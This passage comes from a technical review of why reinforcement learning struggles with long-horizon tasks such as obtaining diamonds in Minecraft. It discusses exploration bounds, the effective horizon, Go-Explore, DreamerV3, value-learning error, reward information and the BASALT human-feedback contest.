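episodes, where |S| is the number of states. The number is exponential in H when δ is at least on the order of √(H/d), which can be a small error if there are many features. In another version, a weighted sum of the features identifies the best action in every state without error and by a clear margin. Getting within 1/4 of the best reward still takes on the order of min(2^H, 2^d) episodes.

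These bounds hold even if the agent knows exactly what every action does and only has to find the reward, which is why Du and colleagues say the difficulty is not exploration "in the standard sense". But an agent looking for a rare reward still has to check one ending after another, so the practical effect is much the same. If the agent can watch an expert, however, behaviour cloning needs only a polynomial number of examples in the second version.

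All of these lower bounds apply to the worst case. They prove that no algorithm can solve every long task efficiently, but they don't identify which tasks are hard in practice. Even random exploration succeeded in many Atari games.

### Predicting success with the effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tried to predict which tasks deep RL can solve. Their measure comes from a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), which chooses actions one at a time:

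1. At the current step, try every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. After each sequence, act at random until the end of the episode. Do this m times and average the total reward.
3. Keep the first action of the sequence with the highest average, and move on to the next step.

With A actions and T steps, GORP needs T² × A^k × m steps of practice. Since m equals A raised to the power log_A m, that is the same as T² × A^H, where

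H = k + log_A m.

The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy. It replaces the full horizon T in the exponent of the worst-case formula.

In the 20-decision task with only a final reward, random play after a correct first decision almost never succeeds, so the effective horizon is about 20. With a milestone after every pair of decisions, GORP only has to look two decisions ahead and try each sequence once, so the effective horizon is 2. GORP then needs 20 × 100 = 2,000 attempts, twice the earlier figure, because it searches again at every decision.

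A late reward doesn't always make the effective horizon long. Suppose each correct action earns a point, but the agent receives all its points at the end. Random play after a correct first action still earns one point more on average than random play after a wrong one, so the agent can learn the first action without looking far ahead. A single final reward is hard to learn from because random play almost never reaches it.

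Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure on 155 short, deterministic tasks: 67 from Atari games, 55 from the Procgen collection of generated games and 33 from simple grid worlds. A computer listed every state of each task, so they could calculate the best policy exactly. They trained two standard deep RL algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps on each task. In 104 tasks, the agent could act optimally by always choosing the action that gave the best results when followed by random play. PPO solved 80 of those 104 but only 15 of the other 51.

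Among the tasks that PPO solved, bounds based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with how much practice PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case bound. They also predicted with 86% accuracy whether PPO would succeed. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. PPO and DQN each solved that task in fewer than 1.5 million steps, although the worst-case formula gives about 10^25 steps.

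In a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added randomness by repeating the previous action 25% of the time. A new algorithm based on the same idea found the best policy 85% of the time where PPO and DQN both did, and never where both failed.

The effective horizon was less accurate at predicting how much extra rewards for progress would help. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, while a rival measure reached 0.70 for DQN. The 155 tasks had at most 200 steps and 18 actions, and calculating the effective horizon requires a complete map of the task, which nobody can produce for Minecraft. The idea still suggests why a single reward for a diamond gives an agent so little guidance. If an agent fells a tree and then acts at random, it is scarcely more likely to get a diamond than before.

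### Novelty bonuses and Go-Explore

If the game gives no reward for long stretches, a novelty bonus can reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The agent then trains on r + βb, where r is the game's reward, b measures how unfamiliar the current state is, and β sets the weight of the bonus. In a small world, b can be 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited the state. In a large world, almost no state occurs twice, so the agent needs a way to measure how similar a state is to those it has already visited.

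Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) offered one in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. The method, usually called RND, uses a neural network with fixed random weights to turn each screen image into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers from the images the agent has seen. Its predictions are accurate for familiar images and poor for new ones, so its error serves as the bonus. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the first reward requires a long series of precise moves, so the 2015 agent scored zero. RND scored about 8,000 points, more than an average human player.

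An agent with a bonus of this kind still needs a lot of training. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) describes a combination lock with 20 levels and dead ends, where uniform random exploration reaches the reward about once in a million attempts. PPO with RND eventually did reasonably well, but only after many more episodes.

Rewarding novelty can also distract an agent. In the standard example, the "noisy TV", an agent rewarded for seeing images it can't predict may sit in front of a screen of random static. RND reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In Minecraft, agents can also be distracted by new scenery, which never runs out and rarely contains diamonds.

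In Li and colleagues' experiments, a curiosity bonus helped in one Minecraft task and failed in another. All their agents started from a policy cloned from a scripted expert. When the task was to approach a tree on a plain where trees are scarce, the cloned policy succeeded 2.5% of the time. RL with only a final reward raised this to 4.3%, and a curiosity bonus raised it to 45.8%. When the task was to find diamond ore underground, starting with an iron pickaxe, the cloned policy succeeded 38.9% of the time. RL with only the final reward reduced this to 0.5%, because agents often got stuck in one place. With the curiosity bonus, the rate was 39.3%, barely better than the cloned policy's. Curiosity may have given so little guidance underground because one wall of rock looks much like another.

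Go-Explore, developed by Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, addresses retention directly. *First Return, Then Explore* (2021) argues that agents with novelty bonuses often fail in two ways. An agent may use up the bonus near a promising area, then wander off with no incentive to return. Or it may try to return but take so many random actions on the way that it never arrives.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has reached. In the Atari version, it shrinks each screen image to a low-resolution picture and treats matching pictures as the same place, called a cell. It repeatedly chooses a cell from the archive, favouring those it has visited less, returns there by restoring a saved copy of the game, and then takes random actions. It adds any new cells to the archive, along with the route to them. It doesn't explore on the way back to a cell, so it doesn't lose earlier progress. A second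 training stage turns the best routes into a policy that can cope with some randomness. An early version averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, and more than 650,000 when the developers supplied knowledge of the game.

In a simple combination lock where all mistakes lead to the same dead end, an archive of this kind could solve the 20-decision task in a few hundred attempts without any milestones. But in Du and colleagues' tree, every wrong turn leads to a new state, so the archive would fill with useless branches and the number of attempts needed would again grow exponentially. Go-Explore therefore depends on a definition of "place" that distinguishes progress from other changes of state.

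That is hard to provide in Minecraft. Turning the camera changes the whole image without bringing the player closer to a goal, while gaining an iron ingot changes only a few pixels in a menu. Restoring a saved game requires control over the simulator. A route to a cave in one world is useless in the next. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that learns a policy for returning to a chosen cell, which removes the need for saved games, but that policy has to be reliable.

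### The MineRL diamond contests

From 2019 to 2021, the MineRL contests tested whether human recordings could make up for limited practice. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) describes the first contest's rules. Entrants could use about 60 million recorded frames of human play. Their system could then take up to 8 million steps in the game, about 111 hours of play, and train for up to four days on a machine with one graphics processor. In the final round, the organisers retrained each system themselves, with altered block textures, to stop teams from submitting a finished agent or one tuned to a particular appearance.

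The agent earned a reward the first time it obtained each of 12 items in an episode. The rewards rose along the chain, from 1 for a log to 32 for a stone pickaxe, 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for a diamond. An agent that collected every item would score 1,571, and one that collected only the items before iron ore would score 99. The 2019 winner averaged about 62.

The 2020 contest made it harder to build knowledge of the game into an agent. *Towards Robust and Domain Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers replaced the names of items and actions with lists of numbers whose meaning was hidden. The best average score fell to about 40.

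In 2021 the MineRL organisers kept the research track and added an easier one that allowed any method, including hand-written rules. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) reports that entrants in the easier track obtained a diamond. The winner of the research track had an average score of about 77.

In each year, the best learning systems scored lower on average than an agent that reliably reached stone tools and a furnace would have. They had milestones, human recordings and simplified controls, so their results are weak evidence for any single explanation. They also had less than a tenth as much practice as DreamerV3 later did.

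### DreamerV3

*Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, an agent that found diamonds without learning from human recordings. DreamerV3 uses its own play to train a world model, which predicts what will happen next if the agent takes a given action. It then practices on the model's predictions.

At each step, a neural network compresses the screen image and the inventory into a small set of codes. A second network keeps a memory of earlier steps and uses it, along with the chosen action, to predict the next codes. Other parts of the model predict the reward and whether the episode will end, and reconstruct the image from the codes. Training on stored experience makes all these predictions more accurate.

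DreamerV3 trains its policy inside the model. Starting from a situation in stored experience, it simulates the next 15 steps, choosing actions with its current policy. Another network, the critic, estimates the reward to expect after those 15 steps. DreamerV3 then makes actions that led to better simulated results more likely, without taking another step in Minecraft. This helps with retention, because once an agent has found iron a few times, it can practise around those moments repeatedly.

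DreamerV3 has no novelty bonus to help it find iron in the first place. It relies instead on rewards for milestones and on a small term in its training objective that keeps its actions somewhat random. The agent receives 1 point the first time in an episode that it obtains each of these 12 items: log, plank, stick, crafting table, wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, stone pickaxe, iron ore, furnace, iron ingot, iron pickaxe and diamond. These rewards cover each step towards a diamond, though the agent isn't told the order. It also gains or loses a small amount of reward when its health changes.

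The developers also reduced the number of steps between milestones. Crafting an item takes one action. Blocks break much faster than in the normal game, which largely removes the need for the 60 consecutive attacks described earlier.

Each agent trained for 100 million steps, which Ryu and colleagues put at 1,400 hours of play. In the 2023 preprint, 24 of 40 training runs found at least one diamond, and the 40 runs together obtained diamonds in 50 episodes. Episodes could last up to 36,000 steps, so the runs contained at least 111,000 episodes, and fewer than one in 2,000 succeeded. Li and colleagues list the success rate as 0.01%. In the version published in *Nature*, every run found at least one diamond. The developers also trained PPO and two other standard algorithms in the same setting. Some reached the iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

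DreamerV3's developers removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Each technique for keeping training stable improved performance on average across 14 tasks. Most of the performance came from learning to reconstruct what the agent observed, which is self-supervised, and less came from learning to predict reward. These averages can't show how much each part contributed to finding diamonds, and the tests covered only the learning method, not the milestones or the easier mining.

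### Comparisons since DreamerV3

*Embodied Graph* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the search for diamonds without most of the steps that normally precede it. Its agents started each episode with the necessary tools and, as in DreamerV3's setting, broke blocks quickly. Each method trained for 5 million steps, about 69 hours of play, in three separate runs.

| Method | Stone | Iron | Gold | Diamond |
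|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 85.6% | 25.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Rainbow | 95.8% | 34.2% | 0% | 0% |
| DreamerV3 | 98.4% | 40.8% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Relational World Model | 98.8% | 48.7% | 3.5% | 6.9% |

The first three agents didn't have to learn crafting but still found no diamonds. Stone is everywhere and iron is fairly common, so an agent moving randomly with a pickaxe often finds them, but it seldom reaches a diamond. Rewarding an agent for obtaining the right tool therefore still leaves a long search before the last reward. DreamerV3 had only a twentieth of its original training, so its failure to find diamonds here doesn't contradict the earlier result.

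Wu and colleagues' Relational World Model predicts how a short list of objects will change, whereas DreamerV3 predicts the whole image. Every 50 steps, it chooses an object to approach or act on, and a DreamerV3 agent carries out the movements. Without the part that selects relevant objects, the system found no diamonds. However, the full system did not learn from scratch, because its object detector had already been trained on labelled images. The 6.9% is also an average over only three runs, which varied considerably.

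Agents seem to benefit more generally from help with choosing the next sub-goal. In *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents*, Tang, Allen and colleagues (2026) trained DreamerV3-style agents without expert demonstrations in seven environments, including the MineRL diamond task. Agents given instructions by a pretrained vision-language model, which processes both images and text, did better than the same kind of agent acting alone. Mirror's video model provided similar guidance.

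### Cheap practice in NetHack and Craftax

Minecraft is slow to simulate, so perhaps agents simply need more practice than researchers can afford. Two faster games offer a test.

NetHack is a 1987 game in which the player descends through dozens of randomly generated levels, retrieves an amulet and carries it back out. Death is permanent, and a winning game usually takes tens of thousands of moves. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) turned NetHack into a research environment in *The NetHack Learning Environment*. Because the game's display is only text, one processor core can run thousands of steps a second, and training runs of a billion steps are practical.

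In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, hand-written bots beat learned agents by a large margin (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022, *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*). The overall winner, AutoAscend, followed rules its developers wrote for fighting, eating and exploring. No entry came close to finishing the game.

In *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023), Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus trained networks on AutoAscend's play, including labels for the strategy it was following at each moment. The best networks beat earlier neural agents but remained well behind AutoAscend, and larger networks and more data alone did not close the gap.

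In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) identified one reason why practice after cloning can give disappointing results. At first, the agent spends most of its time on the early levels. While it improves there, it forgets what it had learned from recordings about the deeper ones, so it plays badly when it reaches them. Methods that preserve the old behaviour raised the best score for a neural agent playing one type of character from about 5,000 to more than 10,000 points. The retention problem from the 20-decision example also occurs in this game, where practice takes little compute.

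Language models learn about NetHack from their training text, but early ones made little use of this knowledge when playing the game directly. In *BALROG* (2024), a set of games for testing language models, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues found that the best model averaged only about 1.5% progress through NetHack. The models they tested are now about two years old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. In *Motif* (2023), Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues instead used a language model to guide exploration. They had it judge which of two short game messages described the better event, then turned its preferences across many such pairs into a reward. An RL agent trained only on that reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself.

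Faster simulation gave better results in Crafter, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft with 22 achievements, from collecting wood to finding a diamond. In *Craftax* (2024), Matthews, Beukman and colleagues rewrote the game to run thousands of copies at once on a graphics processor, which made it up to 250 times faster. PPO could then train for a billion steps in less than an hour, and it reached about 90% of the maximum reward. In Wu and colleagues' tests on the original game, PPO had only a million steps and earned 4.2 points, about 19% of the 22 available for achievements. A thousand times more practice was enough for a standard algorithm to learn most of the game without human play or a world model.

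The same paper introduced a harder game, the full version of Craftax, which adds underground floors, stronger enemies, magic and many more achievements. After a billion steps, the best method tested at its release earned only about 15% of the maximum reward. Adding a novelty bonus to PPO made almost no difference.

Crafter has closely spaced achievements, each with its own reward, and a small world in which random movement finds most resources. Conditions like these cut the 20-decision task from 10^20 attempts to 1,000. The full version of Craftax also rewards achievements along the way, but many of them lie beyond dangers that usually kill an unskilled player. Faster simulation allows more attempts, but 1,000 times as many is enough for only three more decisions with ten options each.

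## Learning from delayed outcomes

An agent that obtains a diamond for the first time has explored successfully, but it still has to learn which of its actions led to the diamond. This problem is called credit assignment. Of the 24,000 actions that lead to a diamond pickaxe, a few are essential, many have no effect and some set the player back. A single reward at the end doesn't distinguish between them.

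### Credit assignment and memory

Memory and credit assignment are easy to confuse because both link events far apart in time. An agent uses memory when it chooses an action based on an earlier observation, such as returning to a cave it saw ten minutes ago. Credit assignment means judging an earlier action by a later reward. For example, carrying spare wood underground, where there are no trees, helps only when a tool wears out thousands of steps later.

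*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines memory length and credit assignment length separately. The credit assignment length of a decision is the smallest number n for which the best action earns more reward over the next n steps than any alternative. It is 1 if the best action brings the most reward immediately, and T for the first decision of a T-step episode whose only reward comes at the end.

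Researchers tested agents in a maze where a long corridor leads to a junction with two possible goals, and a clue near the start shows which goal is correct. In one version, the agent sees the clue at once and loses a little reward whenever it falls behind in the corridor. It has to remember the clue for a long time, but it learns immediately whether each step was right. In the other version, the clue is one step behind the starting point, and stepping back to look earns nothing until the agent chooses a goal at the far end.

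Ni and colleagues compared transformers, the type of network behind language models, with an older type called an LSTM. When the agent saw the clue at the start, transformers solved mazes of up to 1,500 steps, while LSTMs began to fail at 250. When the agent had to step back to see the clue, both failed at 250 steps. Transformers did better than LSTMs at around 100 steps, and extra layers helped at that length but not at longer ones.

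The transformers could remember for long enough, and the agents reached the junction, so neither memory nor exploration easily explains the failure. The skills depend on each other, since an agent that hasn't learned to use the clue gains nothing by going back for it. The networks were also small, with at most four layers.

### Policy gradients and variance

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The agent plays an episode, and training then makes its actions more likely if the total reward was better than usual and less likely if it was worse. The simplest version follows the gradient

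∇J = E[(G − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)]

where J is the expected total reward and E is an average over episodes. G is the total reward of one episode, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward of recent episodes. The term ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the network to make action aₜ more likely.

The same number, G − b, multiplies the term for every action. Training therefore reinforces a mistake in a successful episode as much as the action that made the episode succeed. Averaging over many episodes corrects this, because helpful actions occur more often in successful ones. In a longer episode, more actions affect the total, so the average takes longer to settle.

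In the earlier case, an agent earns a point for each correct action but receives all its points at the end. Getting the first action right adds one point to the total. If each of the T actions is correct half the time, luck in the other actions makes the total vary with a standard deviation of about √T/2. The agent then needs about 4T episodes before the one-point difference reaches twice its standard error, which means 400 episodes for a task of 100 actions and 96,000 for a task of 24,000. At 20 minutes each, 96,000 episodes take more than three and a half years of play.

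This growth is linear in T, so it is much slower than the exponential growth that makes exploration hopeless. Developers who can run thousands of copies of a game can cope with it, as OpenAI did in Dota 2. But the example understates the difficulty, because each correct action adds a point regardless of the others. If the agent is rewarded only for completing the whole chain, a correct first action affects the reward only when everything after it also goes well.

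Training can reduce the variance by ignoring rewards that came before an action, since the action can't have caused them. Another way is to replace b with an estimate of how well the agent should do from its current situation. In many RL systems, a critic provides this estimate, but learning it brings a different problem.

### Value learning and accumulated error

Value learning doesn't wait for the end of the episode. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the discounted reward it expects from each state s. After every step, it moves that estimate toward the reward it has just received plus its estimate for the next state:

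V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α[rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

where α sets the size of the correction. This is the temporal-difference (TD) update, and correcting one estimate with another is known as bootstrapping. Q-learning does the same for each combination of state and action, using the highest estimate among the next actions.

Each update carries information about a reward back one step, so a goal T steps away needs on the order of T updates (*GTRL*, 2026). An agent can speed this up by replaying an episode backward, but the value of the first state still depends on a chain of T estimates, each of which may be wrong.

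If every estimate adds the same error ε, the error T steps from the end is

ε(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = ε(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.997 and ε = 0.001, the error 1,000 steps before a reward of 1 is about 0.32, six times the true value of 0.05. Errors in both directions partly cancel out, but the overestimation described earlier pushes Q-learning's errors upward.

A smaller γ limits the accumulation but gives distant rewards almost no weight. At γ = 0.997, a reward 24,000 steps away has a weight of about 5 × 10⁻³². Raising γ to 0.999 increases the weight only to about 4 × 10⁻¹¹.

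An agent can also bootstrap less often by using n-step updates, which add up the actual rewards from n steps before using an estimate. In the example, 50-step updates cut the chain from 1,000 estimates to 20, and the accumulated error falls from 0.32 to about 0.007. But the targets vary more, because each one now depends on the luck and mistakes of 50 actions. If some of those actions were bad, the agent will underestimate how well it could have done.

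### A billion recorded steps

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data alone can overcome a long horizon. They used offline RL, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without acting, so it did not need to explore. They also gave the agent exact positions instead of camera images and checked that the recordings covered what it needed to know.

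The four simulated robot tasks were rearranging eight cubes, solving two versions of a button puzzle called Lights Out, and walking a humanoid through a giant maze. For each task, scripts generated up to a billion steps of aimless activity, such as moving random cubes or pressing random buttons. A billion steps is 1,000 times the usual amount for this kind of research. At test time, the agent had to reach specific arrangements of cubes or buttons, or specific places in the maze.

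The table gives success rates with the full billion steps. "Value learning" is a standard method that uses one-step updates and a penalty for straying from the recorded actions. "Multi-step" is the same method with updates over 25 or 50 steps. Two-level cloning uses one policy to propose a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead and another to pursue it. SHARSA, the team's own method, generates 32 such subgoals and chooses among them using a multi-step value estimate.

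| Task | Cloning | Value learning | Multi-step | Two-level cloning | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 21% |
| Puzzle, 20 buttons | 0% | 16% | 71% | 5% | 96% |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 0% | 16% | 36% | 4% | 71% |
| Giant maze | 0% | 5% | 82% | 19% | 48% |

The maze results come from one million training updates, and the others from about five million.

Multi-step updates changed only how often the agent bootstrapped, and they made a large difference on three of the tasks. Park and colleagues also enlarged the standard method's network 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, and tried other network designs, larger batches and longer training. Some of these changes helped on the maze, but none worked on every task. The recordings weren't the problem, because the standard methods generally improved with more data when the tasks used two cubes or 16 buttons.

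On the eight-cube task, however, multi-step updates didn't help at all, and plain cloning, which involves no bootstrapping, also scored zero. Only methods with subgoals succeeded. Park and colleagues suggest that a policy has trouble with distant goals even when its value estimates are perfect, because the right action can depend on the goal in a complicated way. A nearer subgoal simplifies that relationship. SHARSA's score on this task fell from 36% with 100 million steps to 21% with a billion, and most of the 21% came from one of the five test goals, which it reached 99% of the time.

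A task with eight cubes is longer than a task with two, but it also has far more possible arrangements, so the horizon alone may not explain these results. A simpler experiment isolates the effect of bootstrapping, using another version of the combination lock. This version has 256 to 4,096 states with two actions in each, and a wrong action sends the agent back to the start. The agent learned from recordings that covered every state and both actions equally.

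One-step Q-learning got worse faster than 64-step Q-learning as the lock grew longer. Both versions had similar TD errors, so their estimates were about equally consistent with their own targets. But the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values, and the gap widened with distance from the goal. Bigger networks and slower learning did little to close it. Since both had to learn the same values for the same states, this is good evidence that accumulated error is a real problem and that more data doesn't remove it.

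### Disagreement over Q-learning

In a 2025 essay, *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Seohong Park argues more broadly that current Q-learning can't readily handle tasks of more than about 100 meaningful decisions, and that it needs a new algorithm more than extra computing power. As evidence, he observes that RL's biggest successes didn't use one-step TD learning. OpenAI Five used the policy-gradient method PPO, AlphaGo learned from the results of complete games, and developers mostly train language models with policy gradients.

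That evidence is weaker than the experiments. Board game and text data are easy to generate, so developers in those fields can use policy-gradient methods, which need fresh data from the current policy. Q-learning can reuse old data, and Park mentions that methods of this type have taught a robot dog to walk in 20 minutes. DreamerV3 is also a partial exception to Park's pattern, because its critic learns by bootstrapping, though only after 15 simulated steps and with rewards for milestones along the way.

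*Notes on Q-Learning Scalability*, a response on another researcher's blog, agrees that errors compound from one estimate to the next. A second possible cause, which Park's essay doesn't discuss, is that longer tasks usually have more reachable states. Q-learning has to estimate values across all the situations in its data, while a policy-gradient method only has to deal with those its current policy gets into.

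Multi-step updates shorten the chain by a constant factor, so a long enough task still defeats them. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, tried to make the chain grow only logarithmically. If V(s, g) is γ raised to the number of steps on the shortest route from s to g, then for any state w in between,

V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) × V(w, g),

with equality when w lies on a shortest route. The agent can therefore estimate a long route by joining two shorter ones. In the best case, a route of 24,000 steps needs about 15 rounds of joining instead of 24,000 one-step updates.

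The agent may pick whichever halfway point has the most overestimated value. Park, Oberai and colleagues reduced this risk by considering only halfway points from the same recording, and their method often beat earlier ones on robot tasks of more than 1,000 steps. But it works only for tasks that consist of reaching a given state, and its derivation assumes that actions have predictable effects.

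*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) trains the values of short segments before those of the longer segments that depend on them. This step alone recovers only the value of the recorded routes, so the method adds a multi-step update to combine pieces of different routes. *GTRL*, from the same month, still lists the horizon among the main bottlenecks.

### How much information a reward carries

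Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, approached delayed outcomes from another direction in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He measured how much information training provides. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent succeeds with probability p, learning whether it succeeded provides

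H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average. A predictable result provides less than an uncertain one.

| Chance of success | Bits per episode |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 |

An attempt at making a diamond pickaxe takes about 24,000 actions. If the only reward comes at the end, the attempt provides at most 1 bit of information on average, and 0.08 bits when the chance of success is 1%. Ord estimates that in next-word prediction, each token provides up to 16 bits at the start of training and about 3 once the model can predict most text well. At 3 bits each, 24,000 tokens provide 72,000 bits, about 900,000 times as much as a pickaxe attempt with a 1% chance of success.

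These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns that raw bits aren't the same as useful bits. Much of the information in text is trivial, such as the exact wording of a careless forum comment, while a success signal, though tiny, is always about the task. A small number of relevant bits can also help a lot if the agent already has good candidate strategies to choose from, as a pretrained language model does. Picking the best of 1,000 strategies takes only about 10 bits, far fewer than building one from nothing.

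World models are a bigger problem for the argument, because the limit of 1 bit applies only to the reward. DreamerV3 also learns from thousands of colour values at every step, whether or not it finds a diamond. It relies heavily on reconstructing its observations, which fits Ord's view that dense prediction is a richer source of information. But an agent can accurately predict how a cave looks without learning that diamonds are worth having.

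Failed attempts can also provide more than a single bit of information. An agent that set out for one place and ended up in another has shown how to reach the second place. Hindsight relabelling treats the episode as a successful attempt to get there. An episode of 1,000 steps contains about 500,000 pairs of an earlier and a later state, and each pair is an example of getting from one to the other. Park's robot agents trained on such pairs in a billion steps of data, and the standard methods still failed. So a shortage of information explains why learning from a final reward alone is slow, but not why value learning fails when information is plentiful.

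### Larger networks

Language models improved steadily as developers made them larger, but for a long time RL agents did not. *Parameter Scaling Comes for RL, Maybe*, a 2023 review of the evidence, lists AlphaStar and OpenAI Five as the largest agents then trained mainly by RL. Each had roughly 150 million parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. Most other RL agents had fewer than 50 million, and some performed worse when enlarged. Developers with more computing power used it for more games instead of larger agents.

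Bootstrapping is one likely reason that larger networks have helped less in value learning than in language modeling. A language model's targets are fixed because the words in a document don't change. In value learning, the targets come from the network being trained, so they shift as it learns, and a larger network can fit their errors more closely. Early in training, an agent has also seen only the situations its own poor policy led it to, which gives a large network little to learn from.

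Two DeepMind papers from January 2023 reported better results. One, the DreamerV3 preprint, compared networks of 8 million to 200 million parameters. The larger networks learned faster and finished with higher scores. About 90% of DreamerV3's parameters are in its world model, so most of the added capacity went into predicting observations rather than estimating values.

The other paper introduced AdA, an agent that tries an unfamiliar task several times and improves from one attempt to the next without further training. It practised on billions of generated tasks in a 3D world, such as bringing certain objects together under hidden rules. Increasing its transformer from 6 million to 265 million parameters raised its median score after 13 attempts from 0.77 to 0.95. This benefit depended on the training set-up. In a world with only a flat room, larger networks did worse. A 265-million-parameter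 network trained from scratch learned essentially nothing unless it also learned to imitate a smaller, already trained agent.

Changing how networks estimate values also helped. The usual method trains a network to output a single number and penalises the squared error. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) divided the range of possible values into bins and trained the network to assign a probability to each, much as a language model assigns probabilities to tokens. Larger networks then performed better in several settings, including Atari games and robot manipulation. One explanation is that a single noisy target disturbs a set of probabilities less than a single number. But this doesn't solve the horizon problem. Park and colleagues tried the same type of loss in early experiments and saw no significant improvement.

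The most striking increase in network size came from a method that doesn't use bootstrapping. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Javali and colleagues, 2025) trained networks of up to 1,024 layers, when most RL research used two to five. It used contrastive RL, in which a network is given a state, an action and a possible future state, and learns to distinguish futures that really followed from those taken from elsewhere. The agent then chooses actions that the network rates as likely to lead to its goal. The network's training targets come from what actually happened, as in next-word prediction.

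The agents received no demonstrations and no reward beyond the goal itself. On simulated walking and manipulation tasks, the deeper networks performed 2 to 50 times as well as shallow ones and learned new behaviour, such as a humanoid throwing itself over a maze wall. Contrastive RL with ordinary-sized networks had been one of the better standard methods in Park's giant maze, at 62%, but it scored zero on the eight cubes. Greater depth might change the result on the cubes. However, walking to a point in a maze needs far fewer stages that depend on earlier ones than making an iron pickaxe does, and the 1,000-layer agents didn't attempt anything like Minecraft's chain of tools.

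## Goals that are hard to specify

In the experiments described so far, a program could determine whether the agent had succeeded by checking for a diamond in the inventory, a cube in the right place or a won match. Much of what people do in Minecraft has no such test. A player may want a pleasant view or a house that suits its village, and nobody can write down exactly what counts as either.

### Four senses of "complex goal"

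People call a goal complex for at least four reasons, and each brings a different obstacle.

A long goal takes many steps in the right order. Obtaining a diamond is the standard example. Success is easy to check, and the obstacles are exploration and credit assignment.

A compound goal sets several conditions that must all hold at once. For example, an agent might have to build an animal pen that stands beside a village house, has a gate, holds at least two animals of one kind, holds no other kind, and does the village no harm. An agent that meets each of these five conditions 80% of the time, independently, meets all five only 33% of the time, so a single reward for a perfect pen comes rarely. Separate rewards for each condition come more often, but the agent may settle for the easy conditions, such as leaving the village unharmed, which it can meet by doing nothing.

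Whether an agent has met a fuzzy goal depends on someone's judgement. Building an attractive waterfall, for example, may take few steps, since a player on a mountainside with a bucket of water only has to choose a spot and pour. But no simple program can check whether the waterfall is attractive, so nobody can write the reward.

An open-ended goal, such as thriving, has no end state at which to score the agent. The agent has to choose its own projects and weigh food against safety and building. Researchers usually substitute something they can count. In the survival tasks of Fan and colleagues, an agent must stay alive for a set number of days, which it might do by walling itself into a hole with some food.

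### What a game score provides

The rules of Go determine who wins, which is exactly what the players care about, and a program can apply them to millions of games without human judgment. Atari games award points during play, often every few seconds. In both cases, the game's designers had specified the goal for human players before researchers began training agents on it.

A beautiful view of a waterfall is hard to specify as a reward. A program can measure the number of water blocks, the height of the drop and the share of the screen that is blue, but an agent trained to maximize those measurements might flood the hillside and stand with its face against the water. The programmer could add rules about distance and framing, though each rule would be another guess about what people find beautiful.

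Such goals make up about half of Fan and colleagues' suite, which has 1,560 "creative" tasks that a program can't score, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside, alongside 1,581 that can be scored automatically. The team wrote 216 of the creative tasks, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and got the other 302 from the language model GPT-3.

### The BASALT contests

In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) proposed a contest built on goals of this kind. They wanted methods that make a system do what its designers intend even when nobody can easily formalise the intention. The contest set four tasks:

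- Find a cave within three minutes, without digging down from the surface.
- Build a beautiful waterfall in the mountains, then move to a spot with a scenic view of it, within five minutes.
- Build the animal pen described above, within five minutes.
- Build a house in the style of a village, without harming the village, and then show it from all sides, within 12 minutes.

The agent also had to end each episode itself, and so had to recognise when it had finished. Entrants received recordings of people doing the tasks but no reward function. To score the entries, people watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the better one. A rating system called TrueSkill turned these choices into a rating x for each agent. The organisers then rescaled the ratings within each task to

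(x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

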